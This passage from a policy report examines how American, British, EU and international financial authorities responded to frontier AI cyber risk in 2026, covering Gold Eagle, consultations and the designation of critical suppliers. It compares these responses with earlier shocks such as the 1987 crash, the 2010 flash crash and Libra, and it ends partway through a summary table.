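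In August CISA and the Treasury introduced software to do the first part of this work. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (2026), it takes in reports, removes duplicates and checks whether each flaw seems real. Suitable reports then go to VINCE, an existing system that specialists at Carnegie Mellon University use to help researchers and software makers deal with flaws before making them public.

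SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) notes that Gold Eagle cannot order anyone to fix anything. Participation is voluntary, and the government did not initially say which companies were taking part. Anthropic said it would join.

A month after the launch, security experts doubted that Gold Eagle would achieve much, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, said the Carnegie Mellon group could not afford the analysts it would need. Reports could then go unread for weeks or months. That would defeat the purpose, because attackers can turn some new flaws into working attacks within minutes.

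Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security firm Chainguard, expected most people to keep reporting flaws directly to the software's maker. He also thought the checking step had become less useful because companies were better at separating real flaws from false alarms. A central list of unrepaired flaws would also be a tempting target, since a thief who stole it could attack many products at once.

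Alex Stamos, security chief at the firm Corridor, wanted the government to rebuild CISA instead. Congress had given CISA the job of warning companies about flaws, but the administration had cut its staff and frozen many of its partnerships. The Treasury knows the banks well, but it lacks CISA's long relationships with researchers and software makers. Private companies had also started their own schemes. JPMorgan Chase supports one called Athena, which focuses on open-source software.

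The same experts saw uses for Gold Eagle. The government knows things about hostile states and criminal groups that a software company does not, so it can help decide which flaws to repair first. It can also tell small banks about a patch and explain what to do if they cannot install it. Moussouris thought the clearinghouse could be valuable if it started small and confirmed each flaw before passing it on.

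She also advised the Treasury to record a baseline, because otherwise "nobody will ever know if this helped". Without one, the number of reports received would measure only Gold Eagle's activity. The Treasury would need to publish how long confirmed flaws stayed unrepaired before and after the launch, and how many of them a small bank learned about sooner because of Gold Eagle. Public evidence up to December shows that the clearinghouse exists and its software works, but gives no good reason to think that banks are repairing flaws faster.

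The legal protection for companies sharing information with Gold Eagle was also uncertain. Companies that share information about cyber threats rely on protections in a 2015 law, which as of July were due to expire on 30 September, according to National Law Review's *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). A bank considering sending reports to Gold Eagle should check whether Congress has renewed those protections.

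### The voluntary review and Congress

On 3 August the administration announced that it had finished the framework for voluntary review on time. It did not publish the document or say when companies would start using it, according to Fortune (2026). Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had sent comments on a draft in late July. They are the most likely users, but commenting on the draft doesn't mean they will submit models for review.

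Releases later in the year do not show which companies take part in the reviews. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September and Anthropic launched Mythos 5.2 in November, but either company could have shown its model to the government under an older testing agreement or a private promise. Anthropic's June commitments already covered future models. Without a public list of reviews, a bank buying a model cannot tell whether the government has tested it.

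Senator Mark Warner and four other Democratic senators complained on 4 August about unpredictable oversight and unclear standards for judging a model's danger (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). They had a good case on the standards, because a classified test can have a public procedure. The government could also publish the number of models it has reviewed without revealing any test questions.

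By September the concern had spread beyond Warner's party. *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing* (Williams, 2026) reports that both Democrats and Republicans raised anxieties about AI when Bessent testified to the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September. Bessent had become one of the administration's main voices on AI, but the Treasury still had no power of its own to review or restrict a model.

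Only Congress can give the government a lasting power of that kind. On 4 June, two days after Trump signed the order, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act. It would also suspend state laws on AI model development for three years, which made it controversial, according to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives* (2026). The narrower Remote Access Security Act would settle whether the Commerce Department can control remote access at all. But unless Congress also requires the department to give its evidence and hear the company's reply, a secretary could still impose or lift the next restriction in an afternoon.

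## Turning the response into rules and international standards

Howard Lutnick could end the restriction on Anthropic's models with a letter because the restriction was not based on a published rule. Binding rules are harder to drop, but they usually take years to make. By December 2026, the closest Britain had come to one was a consultation on cyber and technology risk. Regulators had planned it a year before the Mythos announcement, and it will produce guidance rather than binding rules.

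### From a warning to a binding rule

An authority first needs a legal power that covers what it wants to do. The *Prudential Regulation Authority Business Plan 2026/27* sets out the objectives that Parliament gave the PRA, which include supporting the competitiveness and growth of the British economy. The PRA can write rules to pursue those objectives for the banks and insurers it authorises, but not for Anthropic. If an authority lacks the power it needs, the government has to get a bill through the legislature before anyone can start on the rule.

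Next, the authority publishes a draft and usually allows about three months for comments. It also has to estimate the costs and benefits. In Britain, a statutory panel gives the PRA and the Bank of England independent advice on these estimates (PRA, 2026). The authority then considers the replies, writes the final text and gives firms time to comply. For large projects, it often publishes a discussion paper with questions before it writes a draft.

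| British measure | First published | Final text | When firms had to comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fitting PRA rules to a new Treasury regime on overseas requirements | February 2026 | July 2026 | Set case by case |
| Reporting of incidents and outside suppliers | December 2024 | March 2026 | March 2027 |
| Operational resilience | July 2018, as a discussion paper | March 2021 | March 2022, with full compliance by March 2025 |

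The first measure took only five months, from the PRA's proposal on 19 February (PRA, 2026) to the final text listed in its July digest (PRA, 2026). But the PRA was adapting its rules to a decision that the Treasury was already making. The operational resilience rules, which placed new duties on firms, took nearly seven years. FF News' *UK Finance responds to Bank of England, FCA and PRA discussion paper* (2018) reports that the industry welcomed the first document, a discussion paper. Formal proposals followed the next year, according to MoneyAge's *Supervisory authorities publish new operational resilience proposals*.

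If a regulator had proposed a rule on the day Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and worked as fast as the British authorities did on incident reporting, it would finish the text in July 2027. Firms would have to comply from July 2028.

Some of that time goes into improving the rule. After consulting on incident reporting, the FCA removed duplicate reports for payment companies and credit rating agencies, and let most of the firms that only it supervises use a short form. British law allows the regulators to skip consultation when the delay would harm consumers or endanger firms. They didn't do so after the Mythos announcement, and it is hard to see what an emergency rule would have added, since existing rules already required firms to be resilient.

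The cost assessment is particularly difficult for rare disasters. *The value of resilience*, a British government paper, cites modelling by the accountancy firm KPMG of losses from ransomware, which locks a firm's data until it pays. In many years a firm may lose nothing, but in a one-in-a-hundred case a large financial firm could lose nearly £466 million and a mid-sized one more than £230 million.

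A 1% chance each year of losing £466 million is an expected loss of about £4.7 million a year. A rule that would prevent that loss but cost each large bank £10 million a year looks like poor value, but the calculation leaves out the harm to customers who can't pay their rent and to other banks waiting for payments. A financial stability authority cares most about these harms and has little data on them.

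The British government has asked for more of this analysis. On 28 October the Chancellor, John Healey, wrote to Andrew Bailey about the work of the Financial Policy Committee (FPC), the Bank of England committee that watches for risks to the whole financial system. Legal 500's *Chancellor Sets Out Recommendations For The Financial Policy Committee* (2026) reports that he asked it to consider the risks from frontier models and AI agents. He also asked it to support growth and, wherever practicable, to back its proposals with robust figures on their impact. Asking for figures is sensible for most policies, but it gives more weight to costs that banks can itemise than to a disaster that has not happened yet.

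### The British consultation began before Mythos

In April 2025, the *Prudential Regulation Authority Business Plan 2025/26* (2025) announced a consultation that year on how firms manage information and communication technology. The regulators planned to open the consultation in the second half of the year, according to A&O Shearman's *UK PRA business plan 2025/26* (2025). They missed that target, and in January 2026 the *UK Regulatory Initiatives Grid* (2026) still listed the consultation as forthcoming.

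After Mythos appeared, the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 26 June 2026* (2026), published in July, presented the coming consultation as part of the authorities' support for firms facing frontier AI. The regulators published the consultation on 19 November, about a year late.

So Mythos did not cause the consultation, although it probably changed the contents and gave the regulators a reason to finish. It may equally have delayed them, if they had to rewrite a draft from 2025. The early start is an encouraging sign that the work will last, because the regulators had planned it before anyone was alarmed. The project has also survived a change of leadership. Sam Woods ran the PRA when it planned the work. The Bank of England's July *Financial Stability Report* (2026) records that Katharine Braddick took over on 1 July, and she published the draft within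 five months.

The final text will combine a supervisory statement from the Bank and the PRA with FCA guidance that sits outside the FCA's rulebook. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer report that it will cover banks, building societies, most insurers, clearing houses and payment systems, and firms already subject to the FCA's operational resilience rules. It will also cover some cryptoasset firms from October 2027. British branches of foreign banks are outside its scope, but regulators may refer to it when judging how a branch applies its parent's defences.

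The draft covers the whole course of an attack, from controlling who can log in to learning from the incident. A&O Shearman describe a conflict between containing an attack and keeping services running, which firms will want the regulators to resolve. An AI-driven intruder can steal passwords and try them on many systems at once. To stop it, a bank may have to cancel the credentials its own systems use, or take those systems offline. That could interrupt a service for longer than the bank's own limit for tolerable disruption, and the bank would then face regulatory consequences even though it had contained the attack properly. Stating which duty comes first would help firms more than further guidance on governance.

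Replies to the draft are due by 26 February 2027, so firms are unlikely to see a final version before the spring. The British response has hardened slightly, because the draft gives examiners more detailed criteria for assessing firms.

In June the FPC wanted the authorities to consider how resilient smaller technology providers should be, how thoroughly firms should be able to recover from a severe attack, and whether they might need shared infrastructure to do so. The draft doesn't settle these larger questions, though its passage on rebuilding critical systems partly addresses recovery. Someone would have to own and fund a shared recovery site, and the authorities would need power over companies that aren't banks to impose higher standards on software suppliers.

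### Designating critical suppliers

Both the EU and Britain have created such a power, but only for suppliers that they formally designate as critical.

Under DORA, the EU's three financial supervisory agencies choose which companies to oversee. They consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how many important financial firms depend on it, whether it supports essential functions, and how easily firms could replace it. One of the agencies then becomes the lead overseer for each company. It can demand documents, inspect premises and recommend changes, and it can impose daily penalties on a company that refuses to cooperate with its inquiries. A company may decline to follow a recommendation if it explains why. As a last resort, national supervisors can tell banks to suspend their use of the service.

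The agencies published their first list, of 19 companies, in November 2025. It included Amazon, Google and Microsoft for their cloud businesses, but no specialist AI developer such as Anthropic or OpenAI. The agencies revise the list every year, so the current one may differ. They work from the contract registers that financial firms submit, so a supplier whose products banks adopted in the summer of 2026 may not stand out in the data until 2027.

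In Britain the Treasury designates suppliers, and the regulators then supervise the services those suppliers provide to financial firms. The regulators proposed their rules a year after a discussion paper. Nikhil Rathi of the FCA said at the time that when a few suppliers serve many financial firms, one supplier's failure could have a major impact, according to FF News. The rules took effect in January 2025.

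By January 2026 the Treasury had not designated a single company under the regime. The House of Commons Treasury Committee complained about this that month, three months before Mythos, and urged the Treasury to designate the AI and cloud providers on which the financial system depends. The committee cannot oblige the Treasury to act, and in June the FPC was still stressing the importance of making the regime operational.

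The case for using the power is getting stronger. In the survey that the Bank and the FCA published in October, the three largest cloud providers accounted for 79% of the provider relationships that firms reported. The three largest sellers of access to AI models accounted for 54%, according to Lewis Silkin. Banks often buy models through the big cloud companies, so overseeing those companies would indirectly cover some AI services.

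Designation would address only part of the problem, though. An overseer could ask Anthropic how it would keep a service running, how much notice it would give before withdrawing a model, and how quickly it would report a breach. This would protect banks that use the model, but it wouldn't stop a criminal from using the same model, or one downloaded from a Chinese developer, to attack a bank that has no contract with either company. The spring warnings were mainly about such attacks.

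### What international bodies can require

The international bodies can't make law, but they differ in how much pressure they can apply to a country.

| Body | Relevant work | What it can oblige a country to do |
|---|---|---|
| Financial Stability Board (FSB) | Consultation on sound practices for adopting AI; Bailey's August letter to the G20 | Members have agreed to follow international standards and accept reviews by other members; there is no legal penalty |
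| Basel Committee | General principles on operational resilience and outside suppliers | Members promise to adopt its standards; it publishes which of them have done so |
| IMF | Analysis of how AI-enabled attacks could cause correlated failures | Members must take part in regular reviews of their economies; they may ignore the advice, unless it becomes a condition of a loan |

The FSB's consultation, which was under way by June, concerns the responsible adoption of AI by financial firms and includes some material on cyber risk from frontier models. A bank could follow every adoption practice and still be slow to patch its systems. The final text also won't bind any AI developer.

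In his August letter, Bailey went further and also raised procedures for releasing new models. But ministers do not have to act on a letter from the FSB's chair, or reply to it. A finance minister who agreed with Bailey would have to persuade colleagues in charge of technology or national security to write such a procedure.

The Basel Committee has more influence over banks because its members usually turn its standards into national rules, though slowly. The committee finished most of its last big package on bank capital in December 2017, and in June 2026 the PRA was still consulting on adjustments to the British version. At that pace, a Basel standard on frontier AI would reach British banks in the mid-2030s.

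Non-binding texts can be adopted faster than binding ones. The British draft on cyber resilience draws on work by the Basel Committee, the FSB and the bodies that set standards for payment systems, as well as on DORA. Once a national supervisor copies a principle into its own guidance, banks have to take it seriously, whatever its international status. National guidance is probably the most useful route for the FSB's sound practices. The way to judge them is by how many supervisors use them in examinations a year after publication.

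On 26 November, Bailey called for more international cooperation, especially involving China, to test new models before and after their release. His reason was that "AI does not stop at the borders" (Milliken and Seers, *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*). The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published the same day, added support for his call. It said that AI agents and open-weight models had become more sophisticated since July, and that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control agents, alone or in groups.

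Testing after release doesn't need much diplomacy. British and American testers assessed the Chinese model Kimi K3 together, and anyone can examine a downloadable model. Testing before release needs more, because the developer has to hand over an unreleased product and a foreign government may learn how to use it for attacks. Governments would have to agree which models qualify, who sees the results, and what happens when a model does badly. If the developer can release the model anyway, testing gives banks only a warning, which protects them only if they act on it. The warning could still be valuable, since three weeks' notice that the next open model can turn published patches into attacks would let banks clear their most dangerous patch backlogs.

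The US Treasury, under Scott Bessent, already talks to China about AI. The incident-warning system that the American side planned to propose in September would depend on each government being willing to admit that something had gone wrong. It would not set a standard for developers or give either country a right to test the other's models. Its value to banks would depend on how soon the Treasury passed warnings to the Federal Reserve and the operators of private payment systems.

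### Whether finance authorities should regulate AI developers

The argument for new rules on developers is that banks can't fix the problem alone. A bank can patch its own systems faster, but it can't decide whether a company releases a model that finds flaws in everyone's software. Even as a customer, it may have little bargaining power, because three companies supply more than half of the market. If a failure would spread through the financial system, the bank and the developer together will spend too little on preventing it, because other people bear much of the cost. Financial regulation exists largely to correct this kind of problem. Voluntary arrangements can also end whenever a company or a minister changes course.

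The opposing argument is about competence as well as law. The PRA's staff can examine a bank's capital and recovery plans, but they don't know how to test whether a model's safeguards would survive a determined attacker. The AI Security Institute has spent years learning to do that. A central bank that approved a model would also take some of the blame when the model went wrong, and people might then doubt the bank's judgement on other matters. Developers also sell to hospitals, power companies and armies, so a rule written for banks could distort decisions that have little to do with finance.

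Legal 500 reports that on 13 October Nikhil Rathi told MPs the FCA wanted to make full use of its existing powers before seeking new ones over AI. He accepted that the boundary of regulation might eventually have to move, because it excludes AI tools that give people general financial information without a personal recommendation. He considered this a question for society and Parliament. The same reasoning applies more strongly to cyber-attacks, where the FCA has less expertise.

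This modesty is partly self-interested, because an authority with no power over developers can't fail at regulating them. *Cyber resilience in financial services* (2026), a law firm article published by Mondaq, argues that British regulators have not yet used all their powers over firms with weak cyber security, and predicts that this will change. That supports Rathi's order of work, since new powers would not make up for leaving existing ones unused.

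On balance, the case against a finance authority licensing models is convincing, but it can reasonably regulate what developers sell to banks, including by requiring notice of withdrawal, incident reports and joint outage rehearsals. A body that can test a model should decide whether it is safe to release. Finance officials should have a formal right to be heard in that decision, because the testers may not know, for example, that half the country's payments depend on one old database product.

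### How rule-making fails

A draft rule can fit one model too closely. If a supervisor had written a rule in April requiring banks to test their systems against Mythos Preview, most banks outside the United States could not have complied, and Anthropic would have released a successor before the consultation closed. Lutnick's June letter had a similar fault, since it covered two named products but not GPT-5.5.

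The British regulators avoided it by keeping their draft technology-neutral and leaving AI to their separate paper. They have asked the industry whether such papers are useful. This is a good design, but a bank can ignore the paper, and if few firms say they have read it, the regulators have an easy reason to stop updating it. Examiners could keep it in use by asking each bank which of the paper's practices it had tried and rejected.

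Other projects stop because nobody wants to finish them. In October 2022 the British regulators published the Bank of England's *DP5/22* (2022), a discussion paper on AI and machine learning in finance. A year later they summarised the replies but made no policy proposals. That may have been the right decision, because many respondents saw no need for separate AI rules, and a rule written before modern AI agents existed might have become outdated. But it meant that in April 2026 officials had only their existing general rules to build on.

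The cyber consultation has done better so far. It was part of a published work plan and interprets duties that examiners were already enforcing, so Braddick could take it over without making the case for it again. The harder part comes after 26 February, when banks will have given their cost estimates. Rebuilding critical systems from scratch is among the most expensive proposals in the draft, and it is the first one to check in the final text.

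## What happened after earlier technology shocks in finance

British regulators could still finish, soften or drop their draft on cyber resilience, and earlier technology shocks in finance give some idea of how such projects turn out. This comparison covers officials' public responses to a technology failure, a theft or a new product that alarmed them. Each response came within about a year of the trigger and before 2024, which leaves time to see the result. Proposals that never became rules are included, because leaving them out would make responses seem to last more often than they do. The comparison covers 13 responses to seven events, most of them American.

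### The 1987 crash

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large American companies, fell 22.6%, still its largest one-day percentage fall. Many people blamed program trading, in which computers send orders for a whole basket of shares at once. The two main remedies officials approved were a pause in trading across the entire market, which still exists, and a limit on one kind of program trading, which no longer exists.

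The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the main American markets regulator, approved the pause as a trial exactly one year after the crash. Trading would stop for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing of Amendment* (2022).

This design weakened as share prices rose, because the thresholds were fixed in points. In 1988, 250 points was about 12% of the Dow. The SEC raised the first threshold to 350 points in 1997, but when the market first hit it that October, the fall was only 4.5%. Trading resumed after half an hour, and prices fell until they hit the second threshold. The following year the SEC switched to percentages, starting at 10%. That was too high to halt trading during a 9% plunge in May 2010, so in 2012 the SEC lowered the thresholds to 7%, 13%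 and 20%.

The halts then went unused until March 2020, when the pandemic set them off four times in eight trading days. More than 9,000 shares and funds stopped trading on time, although about 5,000 options trades went through anyway and had to be cancelled. The New York Stock Exchange concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC found the evidence for this inconclusive, but agreed that the halts had worked as designed and had apparently done no harm.

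The SEC made the trading halts permanent in March 2022, more than 33 years after the first trial began. It had objected that an earlier version included no continuing check on whether the design still suited the market, and before it agreed, the exchange had to promise to join regular tests and to report on every future halt within six months. Such a check may soon be useful, because the halts were designed for the daytime session. American exchanges expected to begin trading 23 hours a day, five days a week, by 6 December 2026, according to Mondaq's *23x5 Trading Comes To US Exchanges* (2026). Regulators will have to decide what should happen if prices collapse overnight.

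The limit on program trading, the New York Stock Exchange's Rule 80A, came sooner. The SEC approved it in April 1988, six months after the crash. Its later, better-known form restricted index arbitrage, which exploits gaps between the price of a group of shares and that of a futures contract on them. If the contract is cheaper, a trader buys it and sells the shares, which pulls the two prices together.

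The exchange proposed that version after another sharp fall in October 1989. WatersTechnology's *Proposed Curbs On Programs Meet Opposition* describes public outrage over program trading but reports that most people who wrote to the SEC opposed the change. The change went ahead in 1990. Once the Dow had fallen 50 points in a day, index arbitrageurs could sell shares only in ways that did not push prices down further. A matching limit applied to buying when the market rose.

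This rule had the same flaw as the early halts, because its 50-point trigger was about 2% of the Dow in 1990 but well under 1% by 1998. The limits took effect 9 times in 1993 and 366 times in 1998. In 1999 the SEC let the exchange use a 2% threshold instead. That threshold would have cut the 1998 figure to 42, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Proposed Rule Change by the New York Stock Exchange, Inc* (1999).

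The SEC already doubted that the rule should exist. It wrote that "it may make little sense to single out index arbitrage" from other program trading, since arbitrage keeps related prices aligned. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange, where the futures traded, called the rule an artificial constraint. The investment firm Neuberger Berman objected that a looser rule would make prices more volatile and hurt small investors. Economists who tested the 1990 version found that it greatly reduced index arbitrage, but share and futures prices stayed linked, though gaps between them took longer to close.

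In October 2007 the exchange abolished the rule by filing a notice that took effect immediately. It argued that the limits by then neither restrained nor increased volatility and covered only one of many trading strategies. It had received no written comments on the change, according to the SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2007), and the public anger behind the rule had long since passed.

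Abolishing Rule 80A was probably right, but it took more than 19 years. The rule targeted the technique that people blamed in the 1980s. The market-wide halts stayed useful for longer because they respond to a steep fall whatever its cause, and regulators could update them by changing a number.

### The flash crash of 2010

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered most of the loss within about half an hour. Shares in a few well-known companies briefly traded for a penny, and exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades. Regulators then introduced four measures, some much more quickly than others.

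The quickest response was a pause in trading for single shares. On 10 June, five weeks after the crash, the SEC approved a trial that would stop trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved 10% within five minutes. Regulators did not publish their full explanation of the crash until the end of September. They could act before then because a pause gives people time to think, whether the cause is a faulty algorithm or a typing mistake. In 2012 the SEC approved a stronger replacement, which prevents trades outside a moving band of prices, and in 2019 it made the replacement permanent.

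The market access rule followed in November 2010. Some brokers had let high-speed traders send unchecked orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name. The rule required automatic checks, such as limits on the size of orders. The SEC had proposed it in January, four months before the crash, so the process took longer than the six months from crash to rule. The crash gave regulators a reason to finish work they had already started, much as the Mythos announcement did for the British consultation.

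The rule did not prevent the next disaster. In August 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent millions of unintended orders and cost the firm about $460 million in 45 minutes. The SEC fined Knight $12 million the following year, in its first case under the rule. The case is good evidence that the SEC was applying the rule, but that did not mean firms had working controls.

The SEC adopted Regulation SCI in November 2014, four and a half years after the flash crash. The rule requires exchanges and other important market operators to test their systems, keep backups and report serious failures to the SEC. The SEC had asked for much of this in voluntary guidelines since 1989, after the 1987 crash. It made the duties binding once the flash crash, Knight's losses and Nasdaq's mishandling of Facebook's stock market debut had shown the limits of the voluntary approach. Voluntary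 guidance can therefore become binding, but in this case it took 25 years and several expensive failures.

The fourth measure was a consolidated audit trail, a database that the SEC proposed on 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash. It would follow every order across all exchanges, from when a broker received it until it was executed or cancelled. At the time, regulators who wanted to reconstruct a day's trading had to combine records from many sources, which was slow and prone to error. Grygo's *SEC Implements Cost Savings Plan for CAT System* traces the project to the demand for better monitoring after the flash crash.

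The SEC adopted the rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan for the system in 2016. The exchanges reported that the audit trail was complete on 15 July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

By then the SEC had begun to cut it back. In 2020 it let the exchanges leave out Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025 it exempted American customers' names and addresses, and in January 2026 it made the removal of personal data permanent. Regulators can still see that one customer is behind a series of trades, but they have to ask the brokers who that customer is.

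The other complaint was cost. In 2016 the SEC expected the system to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the first budget for 2025 exceeded $248 million. Growth in electronic trading explains part of the increase. The plan was based on about 14.6 trillion records a year, and the system received 154 trillion in 2024. In 2025 a federal appeals court also threw out the system's funding arrangement.

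The SEC responded by reducing what the system had to do. It cut how long data must be kept from six years to five in 2025 (Katten, *Declawing The CAT*, 2025), and then to three in March 2026. It expected the March changes to save $50 million to $70 million a year compared with the 2025 budget (Newsfile, *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce the Costs*, 2026). The shorter period could matter in slow investigations, because the SEC generally has five years to seek a civil penalty. Grygo reports that some people feared the cuts would lead to the end of the system.

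That now looks unlikely. In June 2026 the exchanges told the SEC that there was "no realistic fallback" to the audit trail, according to *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool* (Corso, 2026). Their claim had merit, because the brokerage industry's own regulator had shut down its older audit trail in 2021, once the new one was reliable enough.

On 20 November the SEC proposed to rescind the 2012 rule and run the audit trail itself, with money from Congress (Newsfile's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026)). Brokers and exchanges would still report much the same information, but to the SEC instead of a body with 29 owners, according to Katten's *Letting the CAT in*. This would settle the dispute over who pays, but Congress could cut the money every year. As of December 2026, the audit trail has been weakened but is still used every day.

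### The Bangladesh Bank theft and the American standards that never came

In February 2016 thieves broke into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and used its connection to SWIFT, the bank messaging network, to send the Federal Reserve Bank of New York payment orders for nearly $1 billion. Of that, $81 million reached accounts in the Philippines. The thieves got in through the central bank's poorly protected computers, not SWIFT's own network, and a police investigator said the bank had no firewall.

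SWIFT announced a security programme in May. The next year it published 16 mandatory controls, such as separating the payment computers from the rest of a bank's network, and told every member to report whether it met them by the end of 2017, 23 months after the theft. SWIFT did this without a new law in any country, because members had already accepted its terms and few banks can do international business without it.

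The programme has since become stricter. SWIFT raised the number of mandatory controls to 25 by 2024 and now requires members to have their answers independently checked. It also lets banks see the answers of the banks they deal with, and it can report members that fall short to their supervisors. A bank with weak controls therefore risks both lost business and scrutiny from its supervisor. The early reports were weak evidence of security because banks assessed themselves. Even the independent checks cover only equipment connected to SWIFT.

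In October 2016 the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC published an early proposal for stricter cyber standards at banks with at least $50 billion in assets. The proposal fits the selection rule only loosely, because the agencies were responding to a general rise in attacks. Their most demanding idea was that banks should be able to restore, within two hours of an attack, the systems on which the whole financial sector depends.

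Banks replied that they already followed several overlapping sets of cyber standards, and that a two-hour deadline could be dangerous because a bank that reconnects a payment system before finding the intruder may spread corrupted data to others. This was a strong objection to setting one deadline for every kind of attack, but a weaker objection to having any standard at all. The agencies never published a full draft rule and later withdrew the proposal.

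Instead, American regulators finished two much smaller measures. In 2020 they issued guidance on resilience for the largest banks, and in November 2021 they adopted a rule requiring banks to tell their regulator about a serious computer incident within 36 hours. A duty to report is far easier to agree on than a duty to recover, because reporting costs little and regulators don't have to decide how quickly a bank must recover. When Mythos Preview appeared, ten years after the theft, they still had no general two-hour recovery standard to enforce.

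### Libra

Facebook's Libra is the closest match to April 2026 because it began with a product announcement, while most of these episodes began with a failure or a theft. On 18 June 2019 Facebook announced plans for Libra, a digital currency that its more than two billion users could send each other. It would be a stablecoin, a digital token whose issuer promises to keep its value steady, usually by backing it with safe assets.

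The same day, the French finance minister, Bruno Le Maire, said Libra must not become a sovereign currency, and Maxine Waters, who then chaired the House Financial Services Committee, asked Facebook to stop work on it. The G7 governments set up a working group, which concluded in October that no such project should start until its sponsors had dealt with the legal and financial risks. Visa, Mastercard and PayPal left the project that month. The remaining members continued on a smaller scale, renamed the project Diem, and sold its assets in January 2022 without launching it.

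The first response succeeded before the new rules arrived, because Facebook needed licences and the cooperation of banks and payment companies, and officials could withhold the licences and discourage the firms from taking part.

The European Commission proposed a law on cryptoassets in September 2020. The EU adopted it in May 2023, almost four years after Facebook's announcement, and the parts on stablecoins took effect in June 2024. One clause reflects what had worried officials in 2019. An issuer must stop creating new tokens tied to a foreign currency if people use them for more than a million payments a day worth over €200 million in one currency area. By the time EU negotiators agreed on the text, stablecoins had also done real harm. TerraUSD, which relied on an algorithm instead of safe assets, had collapsed weeks earlier, in May 2022.

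The United States took longer. On 18 July 2025, six years and one month after the Libra announcement, President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, the country's first federal law on stablecoins. The Block's *OCC races to finalize GENIUS Act stablecoin rules by November* (2026) reports that regulators missed the law's one-year deadline for finishing the detailed rules. The OCC was the first to finish, on 21 October 2026. Mayer Brown's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rulemaking* (2026) reports that much of the work at the Federal Reserve, the FDIC and the Treasury was still at the proposal stage in November.

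Congress had partly protected the law against such delays. According to an OCC (2026) bulletin, the Act takes effect no later than 18 months after its signing, on 18 January 2027, whether or not the regulators are ready.

The OCC's rule requires a stablecoin issuer to hold reserves worth at least as much as its coins and generally to handle repayment requests within two business days, according to National Law Review's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rule* (2026). The OCC softened several parts of its February draft, which had suggested that issuers keep at least 10% of their reserves available daily and 30% within a week. The final rule requires 5% daily and has no weekly minimum, but it adds stress tests of the reserves, according to WilmerHale's *OCC Finalizes GENIUS Act Rule For Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026).

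The OCC also dropped a presumption that certain deals between issuers and related companies were disguised interest payments, which the Act bans, and will instead judge such deals case by case. Banks had argued that rewards for holding stablecoins could draw away their deposits, according to The Block's *First out the gate* (2026).

Officials on both sides of the Atlantic first responded to Libra with warnings and later with laws. The reserve requirements in the GENIUS Act would be familiar to an official who wanted a rule against Libra in 2019, but the purpose of regulation has changed, at least in America. Officials in 2019 feared a private currency that could escape their control, while one declared aim of the Act is to strengthen the dollar by giving stablecoins a legal framework.

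### Three responses that ended in 2025

In January 2021 small investors drove up the price of GameStop, a struggling video game retailer, largely through trading apps. The SEC began to ask whether the apps used prompts and game-like features to encourage excessive trading. In July 2023 it proposed that brokers and investment advisers eliminate or neutralise any conflict of interest in their use of predictive data analytics, technology that predicts or steers investors' behaviour. The rule would bar an app from promoting risky trades to earn the firm more money, even if the firm disclosed the conflict.

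Brokers complained that the definition in the SEC's proposal could cover an ordinary spreadsheet, and that firms normally manage conflicts by disclosing them. The first complaint was a good reason to narrow the proposal. But the SEC's leadership changed before the agency finished the rule, and in June 2025 the new leadership withdrew it along with 13 other proposals. The others included cyber security rules for brokers and investment advisers and an extension of Regulation SCI to more firms. Ten months later, the Treasury Secretary warned bank chiefs about Mythos Preview.

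The second response concerned banks and cryptoassets. FTX, a large crypto exchange, filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. Less than eight weeks later, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC warned banks in a joint statement that issuing or holding cryptoassets on open networks was probably unsafe. The agencies had already told banks to consult them before starting any crypto business, and the FDIC had asked some banks in writing to pause. None of this was binding, but it had a strong effect because few banks will start something their supervisor has called unsafe.

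The agencies withdrew nearly all of it in March and April 2025. Supporters of the withdrawal argued that the agencies had in effect banned a lawful business without writing a rule that anyone could challenge. That criticism of the method is fair whether or not the warning itself was wise. A few letters kept most banks out of a market for over two years and then lost their effect within weeks, which also shows how little the practical effect of guidance depends on its formal status.

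The third was President Biden's executive order on AI, signed on 30 October 2023, 11 months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It required developers of the most powerful models to report on their safety tests, and it gave the Treasury 150 days to publish a report on how financial firms could manage AI-related cyber risks. The Treasury published that report in March 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

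Some of the work survived. The Commerce Department had set up an AI safety institute within days of the order. The new administration kept the institute but changed its mission and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it was still testing models in 2026. The Treasury's report is still available to banks, but nobody is required to follow it up.

### The record by legal form and by harm

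In the table, "reversed before adoption" means that an authority formally withdrew a proposal that had never taken effect.

| Response | Trigger | First official response | Time from trigger to binding rule | Harm first? | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market-wide trading halts | 1987 crash | Presidential task force within weeks | 12 months | Yes | Hardened: permanent since 2022 |
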